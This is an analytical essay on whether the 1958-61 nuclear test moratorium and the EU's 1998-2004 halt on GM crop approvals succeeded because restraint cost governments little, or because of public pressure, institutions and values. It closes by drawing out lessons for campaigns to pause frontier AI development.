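# Low cost of restraint as a condition for technology moratoria won by public campaigns

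## The two halts and what is meant by the cost of restraint

A moratorium is a halt to an activity, whether declared or simply practised, that is not a permanent ban. Two well-known moratoria on a technology followed large public campaigns. From late 1958 to September 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. From October 1998 to May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified organisms (GMOs), mostly crops altered to resist insects or tolerate weedkillers.

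One explanation for both halts is that the governments gave up little by yielding to the public. The United States already had a large stockpile and fresh test data, and Europe's seed biotechnology industry was small. If that is right, a campaign against a technology whose backers have a great deal to lose is likely to fail. To test this explanation, we need to know what each halt stopped and define the cost of restraint more strictly.

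### The nuclear test moratorium

According to Burr and Montford's documentary history, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the three nuclear powers conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. One of them, the fifteen-megaton American "Bravo" test of 1954, dropped radioactive fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and alarm about fallout spread around the world. The campaigners wanted a permanent end to testing. They feared that fallout would contaminate food, and supporters of a complete ban also hoped that it would slow the arms race and keep more countries from getting the bomb. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1952 and 1956, took up the demand.

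The Soviet leadership announced at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its tests unilaterally. US President Dwight D. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did not follow at once. They agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to hold a conference of scientists on whether a test ban could be policed, since a rival that tested in secret would gain on those who had stopped. The scientists concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect any atmospheric explosion of a kiloton or more, and nine in ten underground explosions of at least five kilotons. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, issued on 22 August, Eisenhower (1958) offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. The halt could then be extended a year at a time, depending on a working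 inspection system and progress towards wider arms control.

Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, after all three countries had hurried through a last round of tests. The Americans stopped that day with their series unfinished, and the British stopped too, but Soviet tests went on into November. Eisenhower noted in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that this freed the United States from its offer, but he continued the halt "for the time being". The Soviet tests soon ended, and none of the three governments tested again for almost three years.

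The governments had signed no agreement, so the moratorium rested on parallel statements by their leaders, and those statements grew weaker. Eisenhower let the formal American pledge lapse on 31 December 1959 and promised only to give notice before testing again. Days later Khrushchev pledged not to test unless the Western powers did, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. He abandoned that pledge on 31 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the Soviet Union resumed testing the next day. On 5 September Kennedy ordered American tests to resume underground and in the laboratory (Kennedy, 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*).

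The halt covered only explosions, so no government had to give up a weapon or stop making new ones. Eisenhower had said in his August offer that a suspension of tests was "not, in itself, a measure of disarmament". When the formal pledge lapsed, Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, added that American weapons research, development and laboratory experiments would continue during the suspension. The halt also did not bind France, which tested its first weapon before the moratorium collapsed.

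### The European halt on new GM crops

No president announced the European halt. Under a 1990 directive, nobody could put a GMO on the European market without prior approval. USTR's *First U.S. Submission* (2004), the US Trade Representative's opening brief in a later trade dispute, sets out the steps. A company applied to the authorities of one member state. If they were favourable and no other government objected, the product was approved. If a government did object, the European Commission, the EU's executive, took scientific advice and put a draft decision to a committee of national representatives, where approval needed 62 of 87 weighted votes. If the draft fell short, it went to the Council of national ministers, and if they did not act within three months, the Commission was to adopt it. By October 1998, eighteen GMOs had won approval under the directive.

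In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would have new authorisations of GMOs suspended until the EU adopted full rules on labelling them and tracing them through the food chain. They cited the need "to restore public and market confidence". eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) contains this declaration and a second one, in which seven more governments, including Germany's and Spain's, said they intended not to authorise any GMO until it had been shown to do no harm to health or the environment. Of the EU's fifteen members at the time, only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither.

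Neither statement was a law. In the committee, 26 votes could block a majority for a product, and the five governments that called for suspension held 30 under the treaty's weights. The Commission could still approve a product if the ministers failed to act. The World Trade Organization (WTO) panel that later examined the affair found that actions or inaction by the five states, the Commission or both had prevented approvals, according to the summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law. So the decision lay with several national governments and with a Commission that could have pushed harder for approvals. The European side denied before the panel that any moratorium had existed, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

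Accounts date the halt differently because they count different events. BioWorld reported that the committee last voted in favour of a GM plant in March 1998. The last approval of a GM food came that April, according to CORDIS's *Commission give the green light to GM crop*. *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU* (Tiberghien and Papic, 2006) dates the moratorium from the ministers' meeting of June 1999. The WTO panel found a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, but August 2003 is only the month when the WTO established the panel.

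The last authorisation under the directive came in October 1998, according to *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU*, a Commission paper carried by Times Higher Education. The next approval was the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 May 2004*, which admitted a sweet corn called Bt11. The labelling and tracing rules that the five governments had demanded had come into force a month earlier. Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* reported the decision as the lifting of the moratorium. The period without approvals therefore ran from October 1998 to May 2004, but June 1999 matters more for a question about cost, because that is when governments openly committed themselves.

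The campaign's demands ranged from better procedure to outright abolition. *Towards Meaningful Moratorium on GMO* describes how Greenpeace and the environmental group Ecoropa won an injunction in France against further growing of a GM maize made by the Swiss company Novartis. Paul Lannoye, co-president of the Green members of the European Parliament, said in edie's *Commission challenges the GMO Moratorium* that they wanted the moratorium to last at least until a revised directive was in force, with some means of judging indirect harm to the environment. After the moratorium had ended, Friends of the Earth Europe went much further and called for an immediate end to the sale and growing of all GM food and crops in the EU, in a statement quoted in Just Food's *EU environmental groups accuse EC of double standard on GM issue*.

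Governments delivered something close to the Greens' version. Products that already had approval stayed on the market. Grain from Bt11 maize had been entering Europe legally since 1998, and manufacturers used it widely in animal feed, oil, flour and snack foods, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004). A simplified procedure for foods that regulators judged substantially equivalent to existing ones also seems to have continued unaffected. The United States concedes this in its brief, although it had every reason to present the halt as total. Like the test moratorium, the European halt stopped the next step but left existing stock alone. For that reason alone, each halt required giving up less than the abolition that some campaigners wanted.

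### Whose cost

Here, the decision-maker is the person or body with the power to order or block a halt, such as a president, a national government or a company board. The *cost of restraint* is what the decision-maker expects to lose in security, money or political support by halting a technology. The *cost of continuing* is what the same decision-maker expects to lose by continuing despite public opposition, such as votes, allies or reputation. A decision-maker who weighed only these two costs would halt whenever the cost of restraint seemed lower.

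Both costs are what a government expects when it decides, so a halt that was expected to have a low cost may later prove to have a high one, or the reverse. Political anger counts toward the cost of restraint when it comes from people who want the technology, and toward the cost of continuing when it comes from people who oppose it. Campaigns mainly raise the cost of continuing. A government can therefore accept a halt with a high cost if it expects the cost of the protest to be even higher, so a halt alone is not evidence that the cost of restraint was low.

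The decision-maker's cost also differs from the cost to an industry, to consumers or to society, and the American side of the test moratorium shows how widely these can diverge. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, and senior Pentagon officials held that the country needed tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. For their institutions, a halt was almost entirely a loss. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought a moratorium would also improve the country's image. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," the president told his National Security Council in May 1954. For the American public, an end to atmospheric testing removed a source of harm. Burr and Montford cite a tentative government finding from 2001 that fallout exposure from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than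 11,000 deaths in the United States.

These accounts overlap, because an institution's loss becomes a problem for the president once the institution can make trouble for him. Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission during the four years between his remark and the moratorium.

In Europe, the moratorium offered governments political benefits but caused losses for firms. Tiberghien and Papic describe ministers who adopted it to calm public opinion and gain time for better rules. Stephan (2012), in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs*, points out that European biotechnology companies saw their home market shrink and some of their research sites close or move away. US exporters, who had no vote in the Council, also lost sales. American industry groups, an interested party, put the damage at about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates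 ruling against EU's de facto GM moratorium*. Even if the figure is accurate, European governments did not have to pay it. The losses could reach them only through trade retaliation, and the United States did not ask the WTO for permission to retaliate until January 2008, more than three years after approvals had resumed.

### Three meanings of "precondition"

The claim that low cost is a precondition for a successful campaign can mean three things. Strictly, it means that low cost is necessary, so no campaign wins a halt that the decision-maker expects to be costly. A single clear case of a campaign winning costly restraint would refute this. People sometimes treat it as the claim that low cost is sufficient, so that a campaign wins whenever restraint is low-cost. Low-cost halts that campaigners demanded and never got would count against that claim. The weakest claim is that low cost makes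 success more likely. Individual exceptions do not refute it, and only a comparison across many campaigns, including failed ones, could properly test it.

The two halts are not enough to show which of the three claims is right. Both are successes, and if the cost of restraint was low in both, that fits all three claims, as well as the possibility that cost had little to do with the outcome. Comparing different times within one case helps only somewhat. By 1958 Eisenhower had more test data than in 1954, but he also had science advisers who argued that monitors could verify a ban, and the Soviet government had publicly stopped testing first. Any of these might have led him to halt testing.

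The argument also risks being circular. If we treat a government's agreement to a halt as proof that the halt had a low cost, then low cost becomes a necessary condition by definition and the claim is empty. The evidence on cost has to come instead from what officials said they would lose, what the military or the industry stood to forgo, and what the alternatives were.

Whether low cost is necessary or merely helpful matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. If it is necessary, no campaign can win a halt there while the governments and companies in charge expect to lose heavily by stopping, but if it merely helps, such a halt is still possible, though harder to win. Either way, we need to ask how much those decision-makers would actually expect to lose.

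## The view that campaigns win when restraint is cheap

Economists who study farm policy give the plainest version of this view. In *The Political Economy of Biotechnology*, Zilberman, Graff and colleagues (2015) try to explain why governments regulate genetically engineered crops so differently. They assume that an elected official will support a ban if doing so gains more political and financial backing from groups that want it than it loses from groups that oppose it. The crops' dangers, or their benefits to the country, affect the decision only to the extent that some group cares about them and the official cares about that group.

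### The official's choice

The backing that an official would forgo by refusing a halt is part of the cost of continuing, *C*. The backing that the official would lose by agreeing is part of the cost of restraint, *R*. The official supports the halt when

*C* > *R*

Both sides are sums over groups. Each group's term is the amount the halt would help or hurt its members, multiplied by the weight the official gives them. For a GM crop, *R* is mostly lost support among seed companies, farmers and exporters. For nuclear tests, we also have to include the military advantage a president expects to lose, whether or not any voter notices. The farm economists did not need this term.

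Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign against GM crops would lose a minister six points of support at the next election if approvals continued. The country's seed industry is small, so a halt would lose the minister only three points, one among seed firms and their workers and two among farmers. The minister therefore stops approvals. The same campaign has the same following in a neighbouring country, but the seed industry there is large and farmers already rely on its products. A halt would lose that country's minister nine points, four in the industry and five among farmers, so the minister turns the campaign down.

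The losing campaigners could try to grow by more than half, until *C* passes nine. They could also ask for less. If their proposal lets farmers keep planting the crops for animal feed, and this removes four of the farmers' five points, *R* falls to five. The minister now agrees, unless the exemption disappoints so many of the campaign's supporters that *C* falls to five as well.

A campaign that could take ten points from an official would win in both countries, and one that could take only one point would fail in both. Low cost is strictly necessary only if there is a limit on how much campaigns can hurt an official, perhaps because few voters choose a government based on a single technology. If no campaign could take away more than eight points, for example, none could win in the country where restraint costs more.

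The weights explain how an official can lose little from a halt even when almost everyone else loses a lot. Zilberman and colleagues rate the influence of large biotechnology companies, farmers and environmental organisations as high, and that of consumers as low, because consumers are scattered and spend little of their income on farm commodities. Graff, Hochman and colleagues (2015) write that small farmers and poor consumers in poorer countries stand to gain much from new crops, but each has too little at stake to organise. Their losses from a halt hardly enter *R*. Graff and colleagues also argue that makers of competing pesticides gain from restrictions, which would put part of an industry on the campaign's side.

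California's Proposition 37 would have required labels on genetically engineered food. According to Zilberman and colleagues, 80 per cent of consumers supported it at first, but voters rejected it after its opponents advertised the expense of labelling. The case is an imperfect test of whether cost decides campaigns for moratoria, because the measure would have required labels rather than a halt, and voters also heard about studies suggesting that the crops might cause cancer.

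### Businesses and governments under protest

The political scientist Joseph Luders reached a similar view by studying the American civil rights movement. *Local Struggles* (Luders 2010) compares local campaigns in which businesses, officials and others faced different mixtures of two costs. *Disruption costs* are the losses a movement inflicts on its target, such as the customers a shopkeeper loses to a boycott. *Concession costs* are the losses the target expects from giving in, such as the white customers a shopkeeper expects to lose if the shop serves Black people.

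Concession cost is the cost of restraint under another name. Disruption cost is the part of the cost of continuing that the movement itself causes. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the responses that Luders expects from each combination:

| | Conceding costs little | Conceding costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disruption costs little** | The target follows local custom | The target resists |
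| **Disruption costs a lot** | The target concedes | The target wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

When a strong campaign demands a costly concession, the target looks for a way to quiet the protest without granting the whole demand, whereas under the inequality the campaign would simply win or lose. If Luders is right, even very strong campaigns against a technology that a government badly wants should expect partial or temporary measures.

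Turner and De Fazio tested the theory on Northern Ireland in the autumn of 1968. Civil rights campaigners were demanding fair access to public housing and a vote for every adult in local elections. The minutes of the unionist cabinet record pressure from both directions. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, threatened to cut off money and impose the voting reform from London. Ministers also feared loyalist violence and a revolt among their own voters if they gave way. They wavered, as Luders would expect. The plan they announced on 22 November offered fairer housing and abolished the company vote, but did not give every adult a local vote.

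William Craig, the minister in charge of home affairs, did not fit this pattern. He faced the same pressures as his colleagues but resisted throughout, and lost his post for it. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the calculation should also include ideology and emotion.

### Treaties that ask for little

States choose which treaties to join, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that most treaties ask for only modest departures from what the states would have done anyway. They were answering scholars who had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment, and who inferred that enforcement mattered little. Downs and colleagues compare this inference to praising a school orchestra for making few mistakes after losing most of its rehearsals, without checking whether it has switched to easier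 pieces.

Examples offered for this view include the SALT arms agreements of the 1970s. The interim agreement froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those already under construction. SALT II cut launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both sides had planned.

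Campaigns may go through the same selection. If campaigners drop the demands they cannot win, or governments grant only the demand that requires the least sacrifice, most recorded successes will be halts that required little sacrifice. They will then be weak evidence of what happens when people press hard for a halt that requires a large one.

Downs and colleagues think costly restraint is possible but needs stronger enforcement, because as a treaty demands more, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. In one of their calculations, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of endless retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

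The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are a problem for the argument made by Downs and colleagues. One eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and another cut long-range delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent, with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that these cuts look deep only when compared with the plans of a Soviet system that had ceased to exist. That answer is weak for the missile treaty, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1987, four years before it broke up.

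Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, applies cost and benefit to two environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. The United States pushed hard for it, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gases in rich countries. That year the Senate, again unanimously, urged President Clinton not to accept a treaty that would harm the economy or leave developing countries without commitments. Sunstein argues that American leaders saw one treaty as a bargain and the other as a bad deal:

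| Treaty | Estimated cost to the United States | Estimated benefit to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal | $21 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Kyoto | $325 billion | $12 billion |

The Montreal figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency and are in 1985 dollars. The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer and are in 1990 dollars. The estimated benefits of Montreal were so large mainly because the agency expected the treaty to prevent millions of deaths from skin cancer.

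On these numbers, however, the treaties differ far more in their benefits than in their costs. If we swap the two costs, Montreal still has a net benefit of more than $3 trillion and Kyoto still has a net loss. The comparison therefore supports the full inequality better than it supports the claim that low cost decides the outcome. Sunstein makes a narrower claim about cost, that Montreal's low expected cost weakened resistance from industry and the public.

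The Kyoto figures also appeared in 2000, after the Senate had voted. Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense of the costs and benefits, and the estimates they heard varied enormously. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that the treaty would add $70 to $110 a year to a family's energy bill. An industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household, which Sunstein considers wildly inflated. Magraw (2008) objects that nobody can meaningfully apply cost-benefit analysis to climate change or to the ratification of Kyoto. That objection weakens the estimates more than it weakens Sunstein's argument, because senators could believe the treaty was expensive without a sound estimate. Sunstein also warns against concluding much from two cases.

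### Four predictions

If decision-makers do weigh the two costs in this way, halts should follow a pattern that we can check.

This view predicts that campaigns should win moratoria late, after the main gains from a technology are secure, because *R* includes only what the next step would bring. In 1983 the United States began to press for an international ban on CFCs in spray cans, five years after it had banned most such uses at home. An agreement would therefore have cost it almost nothing more. A campaign that stopped a technology just when decision-makers expected their largest gains would count against this prediction. Evidence that equally strong campaigns succeeded as often early in a technology's life as late would also count against it.

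The view also predicts that halts will exempt the uses that would be most expensive to stop, for the same reason the feed exemption worked in the invented example. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans spared uses that regulators judged essential. European governments tolerate imports of GM animal feed and cotton but restrict food crops, as Zilberman and colleagues note. The European pattern is ambiguous because people may worry more about what they eat than about what they wear, in which case feed and cotton were exempted because *C* was low. Uses that people fear and that would also be expensive to give up provide a better test. The prediction would be wrong if halts regularly covered those uses and exempted cheap ones.

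If this view is right, then among parties under similar pressure, those with the most to lose from restraint should refuse or hold out longest. Deep cuts in the ozone talks were opposed by Britain, home to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers of CFCs. Several governments that embraced Kyoto had promised very little. Russia agreed to keep its emissions at their 1990 level after economic collapse had already cut them to about 70 per cent of it. The prediction fails if the order in which parties resist is unrelated to the size of their losses, for example if large producers give way while countries with no industry to protect hold out. The test is fair only if the pressure is similar, because a country with a large industry may also have a large protest movement.

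Finally, a halt should end when its cost rises, perhaps because a rival pulls ahead or trading partners retaliate. The reverse happened under the ozone treaty, where governments first agreed to halve CFC use and then, as substitutes improved, agreed to eliminate it. The prediction would be wrong if halts survived a clear rise in cost even though opposition to the technology had not grown, or if they collapsed when neither cost nor opposition had changed.

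Path dependence is a rival explanation for why halts last. In the theory Zilberman and colleagues describe, strict rules adopted after a food scare outlast it because firms and the public adapt to the rules and then resist change. Some of that adaptation lowers *R*, since firms that have reorganised around a halt lose less by keeping it. The two accounts therefore disagree only where a halt survives even though *R* has clearly risen.

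### Measuring cost apart from the outcome

None of these tests works if we call a halt cheap because it happened. Sunstein points out that models of rational choice explain nothing until someone specifies what the people choosing care about. If a president's satisfaction at doing right counts as a gain, then a president who gives up a valuable weapon has merely preferred something else, and no halt can be costly on balance. Turner and De Fazio come close to this mistake when they add emotional costs to Luders's scheme. Emotional costs account for Craig, but they could account for anyone unless there is evidence of strong feeling besides the behaviour being explained.

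Downs and colleagues measure the "depth" of a treaty by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so they suggest using the situation when the states signed as a baseline, or projecting the trend from earlier years. For a halt to weapons tests, the equivalent baseline would be the tests already scheduled. For a halt to crop approvals, it would be the products awaiting a decision and the sales their makers expected. Downs and colleagues admit that such baselines are crude, and their difficulty with late Cold War treaties shows how much people can disagree about a treaty's depth when the baseline is disputed.

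Records from before the decision are often better evidence, especially if they weren't written to persuade the public. The Northern Irish cabinet minutes are a good example, because they show ministers discussing both costs before they chose. Public estimates are less reliable because opponents of a halt have reason to exaggerate its cost and supporters have reason to play it down. Compensation can also indicate the cost. Developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol with a ten-year grace period and a fund that began at about $400 million, which suggests that they expected real losses, although they may have bargained for more than they stood to lose.

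The harm a government would suffer by continuing must also be assessed before it decides, using the public pressure visible in polls, boycotts and warnings from allies. Otherwise, a defender of the view can explain any expensive halt by supposing that the pressure was enormous.

A campaign can lower the cost of restraint as well as raise the cost of continuing, so we need to know the cost when the campaign began as well as when the government decided. When chemists first warned in 1974 that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, the United States used nearly half of the world's supply, and manufacturers attacked the science. News coverage of the danger then led American consumers to cut their demand for spray cans by more than half, so the market had already shrunk by the time of the 1978 ban. According to Sunstein, the ban gave American companies a reason to develop substitutes and left them with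 less to lose from the treaty of 1987. Restraint would have looked much more expensive in 1974 than in 1987, and public alarm was part of the reason the cost fell. Measuring the cost only in 1987 would not show whether low cost came before the campaign's success or partly resulted from the campaign.

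## The view that public pressure, institutions and values decided

The rival explanation of the two moratoria gives the public a larger role than winning concessions that already required little sacrifice. On this view, opposition grew too strong for governments to ignore. In Europe, EU procedures also gave opponents a way to act, and attachment to food and farming sustained their opposition after regulators had offered reassurance.

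### World opinion and the American test halt

Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the campaign against nuclear weapons, makes the strongest case for this view of the test moratorium. In *The Power of Protest* (2004), he compares a history of nuclear restraint without the disarmament movement to a history of civil rights laws without the civil rights movement. In *Why Today's Peace Activists Should Not Be Discouraged* (2008), he cites polls from 1957 and 1958 in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured a test ban and 76 per cent of Britons backed an agreement to end tests. In Japan, 89 per cent supported a worldwide ban on testing and making nuclear weapons.

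American officials felt this pressure long before they yielded to it. Burr and Montford show that when Eisenhower complained about America's image in May 1954, he also suggested that the United States could embarrass the Soviet Union by accepting a moratorium. A year later Dulles wrote that the country could not resist popular and diplomatic pressure for arms limits without losing the goodwill of its allies and the support of many Americans. In September 1956, while Stevenson was campaigning against tests, Eisenhower ordered a study of a ban, without result. In June 1957 he told the physicist Edward Teller, a leading advocate of testing, that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms".

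In March 1958 Dulles learned from the CIA that the Soviet government was about to stop testing. He proposed that Eisenhower act first by announcing that the United States would hold no more tests after that year's series. Strauss and the Defense Department opposed this, and Eisenhower did not decide. Dulles may have wavered. *Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster* records a phone call on 25 March in which Strauss said that Dulles had come to agree with him.

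The Soviet announcement six days later revived the proposal. On 26 April Dulles met four outside advisers, together with Strauss, Donald Quarles of the Defense Department and the president's science adviser, James Killian. According to the record enclosed with *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958), he warned them that unless the United States did something within months to show that it favoured reducing arms, it might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years. He said that their governments understood the American position but that their hold on power was precarious.

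In a State Department memorandum to Eisenhower on 30 April, Dulles recommended suspending tests once the current series was complete. The suspension might last six months at first, while negotiators agreed on inspection, and then another year while the inspectors set up their system. Dulles called the testing issue a key to correcting the picture of the United States as a militaristic nation. Further tests would refine the arsenal, but "the slight military gains appear to be outweighed by the political losses", which might end in the country's "moral isolation". American insistence on testing also shielded the Soviet Union from pressure to accept other proposals, on bomb production and aerial inspection. According to Wittner, Eisenhower telephoned the next morning to agree.

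In another conversation that year, Dulles predicted that few countries would want to remain allies or have American facilities on their soil, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He said that Japan's government could not stand with the United States and that the governments likely to come to power in Britain and Germany would not. Campaigners in Tokyo or London could therefore make continuing more damaging for a president they could not vote for or against.

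Even supporters of testing took public opinion into account. According to a State Department paper, Teller and Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested a limit on fallout at the end of July so that public opinion would not force a complete halt. On 12 August Eisenhower told Teller and others that world opinion was more powerful than the new thermonuclear weapons in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. He made his public offer ten days later.

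Wittner probably gives Eisenhower too little credit. He writes that the president took office with no interest whatsoever in arms control. Yet by 23 June 1954, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1954), Eisenhower said he would be the first to endorse abolishing atomic weapons if anyone found a way to guarantee it. His reason was military, since he believed that the United States could win any other kind of war and feared a surprise atomic attack. Ambassador James Goodby similarly objected that a later volume of Wittner's history neglected career officials and too often portrayed presidents as arriving without opinions of their own, according to the Wilson Center.

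The 1954 minutes also show that concern about America's image was not enough. Dulles, Strauss and the secretary of defense advised against a moratorium, although Dulles told the council that all of them had wanted to reach the opposite conclusion. Strauss explained that the country needed a small megaton weapon against enemy aircraft, that this weapon would not be ready to test until 1956, and that the Soviet Union could probably conceal tests of up to 50 kilotons. A halt ending in January 1956 would have suited the Americans technically, but Dulles expected the Soviet government to see at once that it was tailored to American advantage. The council rejected a moratorium, and Eisenhower thoroughly agreed.

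By April 1958 protest had grown, and Killian reported that the United States would lead in warheads after the Hardtack series, the large round of American tests that year. A halt therefore seemed to offer more political benefit and less military loss than before. Strauss disputed both points. On the political benefit, he pointed out that the goodwill from "Atoms for Peace", an earlier American initiative, had soon faded.

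Dulles considered other gestures at the same meeting but found obstacles to each. Reserving outer space for peaceful uses might have ended missile tests while the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and he judged that the loss to national security would exceed the psychological gain. Britain resisted closing the plants that made bomb material because its nuclear power programme depended on them. That left a halt to nuclear testing as the only real possibility. Public pressure persuaded Dulles that the United States had to make some concession, and comparing the drawbacks of each option helped him choose which one to make.

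### How campaigners split supermarkets from seed firms

In Europe, campaigners gained much of their power by turning one part of the food business against another. In late 1996, American soya began to arrive unlabelled, with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. Levidow (2009), in *Making Europe unsafe for agbiotech*, describes how Greenpeace activists in rubber dinghies delayed shipments at several ports. Consumer groups that did not oppose the technology itself joined environmentalists in demanding labels.

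The dispute over GM ingredients threatened supermarkets' reputations because they had been building up their own-brand foods as a mark of quality. Chains began to compete in selling "non-GM" food, although they defined it differently. By 1999 they had removed all GM grain from their own-brand products because they expected a GM label to put them at a disadvantage.

A supermarket could give up GM products at modest expense, whereas a seed company that did so would lose what it had spent years developing. Stephan adds that a few large chains dominated European food retailing, so a boycott had obvious targets. Farming, seed production and grain handling were much less concentrated, which made it easy to keep GM and non-GM supplies apart. In the United States, the businesses nearest the consumer were more dispersed and had less to fear from a boycott. Most big American food businesses opposed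 comprehensive labelling.

Food companies responded to protest in some countries by changing their ingredients across Europe, so farmers who could legally plant GM maize no longer knew whether anyone would buy the harvest. France's large-scale farmers had sought access to insect-resistant maize, which their union expected to make them more competitive, but few planted it.

### How a minority of governments stopped approvals

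Supermarkets could refuse to stock a product, but opponents needed governments to stop regulators from approving it. The five governments that called for a suspension in June 1999 could block a majority in the EU committee, but the Commission could still approve a crop if the ministers failed to act.

Levidow recounts that in January 1997 the Commission approved Bt 176, an insect-resistant maize, against the wishes of most member governments. The European Parliament denounced the approval that April. Critics connected it to mad cow disease, a cattle epidemic that, according to a report by the Parliament, the Commission had covered up to protect the beef market. Austria, Italy, Greece and later Germany banned GM maize that the EU had approved, and the Commission lacked the political authority to challenge them in court.

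The voting rules were therefore only part of the explanation. A minority of governments could delay an approval and force the Commission to take sole responsibility for it. After 1997 the Commission could expect another public attack if it went ahead, and several governments might ban the crop anyway. The same rules still let it override governments, as it had before, but it now had little to gain by doing so.

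Some of the governments that resisted were not responding to mass protest. Denmark wanted to keep herbicides out of its drinking groundwater. Austria was promoting organic farming to help its endangered agriculture survive, and Italy's parliament subsidised local speciality foods. France more clearly changed its mind under pressure. It had led the EU procedure to approve a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape, but a public controversy arose over whether the plant would spread its genes to weeds. In November 1998, after that controversy, France announced that it would not approve the crop for commercial use.

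American opponents had no comparable route. Stephan notes that US states have little say in federal regulators' decisions, while EU governments sit on the committees that decide and also enforce the result. Scepticism in Vermont could lead to a state law on seed labels, while Austrian or French scepticism could help to hold up a crop for the whole EU.

### Why opposition lasted

Stephan thinks supermarkets and voting rules do not explain the nature of public opinion. In his account, many Europeans see farmland as a landscape where people and nature have to coexist, and food as part of national or regional identity. They had already watched, often with regret, as industrial farming displaced older ways of life. GM crops looked like a more radical step in the same direction, so people could object on moral grounds without first working out how dangerous the crops were.

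On this account, campaigners drew on an existing feeling, gave it words such as "Frankenfoods" and "genetic pollution", and found ready allies among small farmers. The opposition was also hard to dispel because its basis was moral. A safety study may reassure someone who fears being poisoned, but it does not address the objection that the crop has no place in the countryside.

Stephan cites a survey from before the food scandals of the late 1990s, in which a sizeable majority of Europeans already considered agricultural biotechnology harmful. In many focus groups nobody used the word "risk", and moral concerns seemed to predominate. Opinion changed little after the EU tightened its rules and created a food safety authority. Only 27 per cent of Europeans viewed GM food positively in 2005, and 23 per cent in 2010. In the United States, by contrast, the discovery in 2000 of GM maize approved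 only for animal feed in taco shells started a debate about regulation, but public attention soon faded.

Culture explains the persistence of European opposition better than its timing. Attachment to traditional food can't have changed much between the approval of Bt 176 in 1997 and the ministers' declarations in 1999. It also didn't make consumers reject GM food automatically. In 1996 the British company Zeneca launched a clearly labelled purée of GM tomatoes, which sold well at first.

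Some countries also fit the cultural account badly, as Stephan acknowledges. Spain and Portugal have strong food traditions but had little public debate about GM crops. Spanish farmers planted insect-resistant varieties on about a tenth of the country's maize fields. Levidow links this to a shortage of animal feed, which suggests that practical need mattered more there than culinary tradition. Denmark joined the call for suspension even though Stephan lists it among the countries with subdued debate. Its parliament and regulators had worried about herbicide-tolerant crops since the mid-1990s, so institutions shaped the Danish position more than public pressure did.

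The Netherlands is Stephan's clearest outlier. It has a strong biotechnology sector and export-oriented farming, and he sees no traditionalist food culture there to offset them. The low-cost view also predicts Dutch reluctance to restrict GM crops, so the case cannot show whether values or economic interests mattered more.

### A rough estimate of the effect of protest

In 2023 a researcher looking for lessons for AI protest groups spent 70 to 80 hours studying the history of GM crops and surveyed six historians. The researcher gives protest an important role but also stresses sympathetic parties in government, national governments' power over EU approvals, and "trigger events" such as mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. These events had no logical connection to the safety of GM food, but they coincided with a steep rise in opposition. Between 1996 and 1999 the share of people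 opposed rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

In a companion survey of several technologies, the same researcher estimated that protest raised the chance of the European halt by 30 to 50 percentage points. This is one person's judgement, not a statistical result. The researcher spent only a few hours on each case in the survey, but could draw on the longer study for the GM estimate. The researcher also disclosed having taken part in AI protests.

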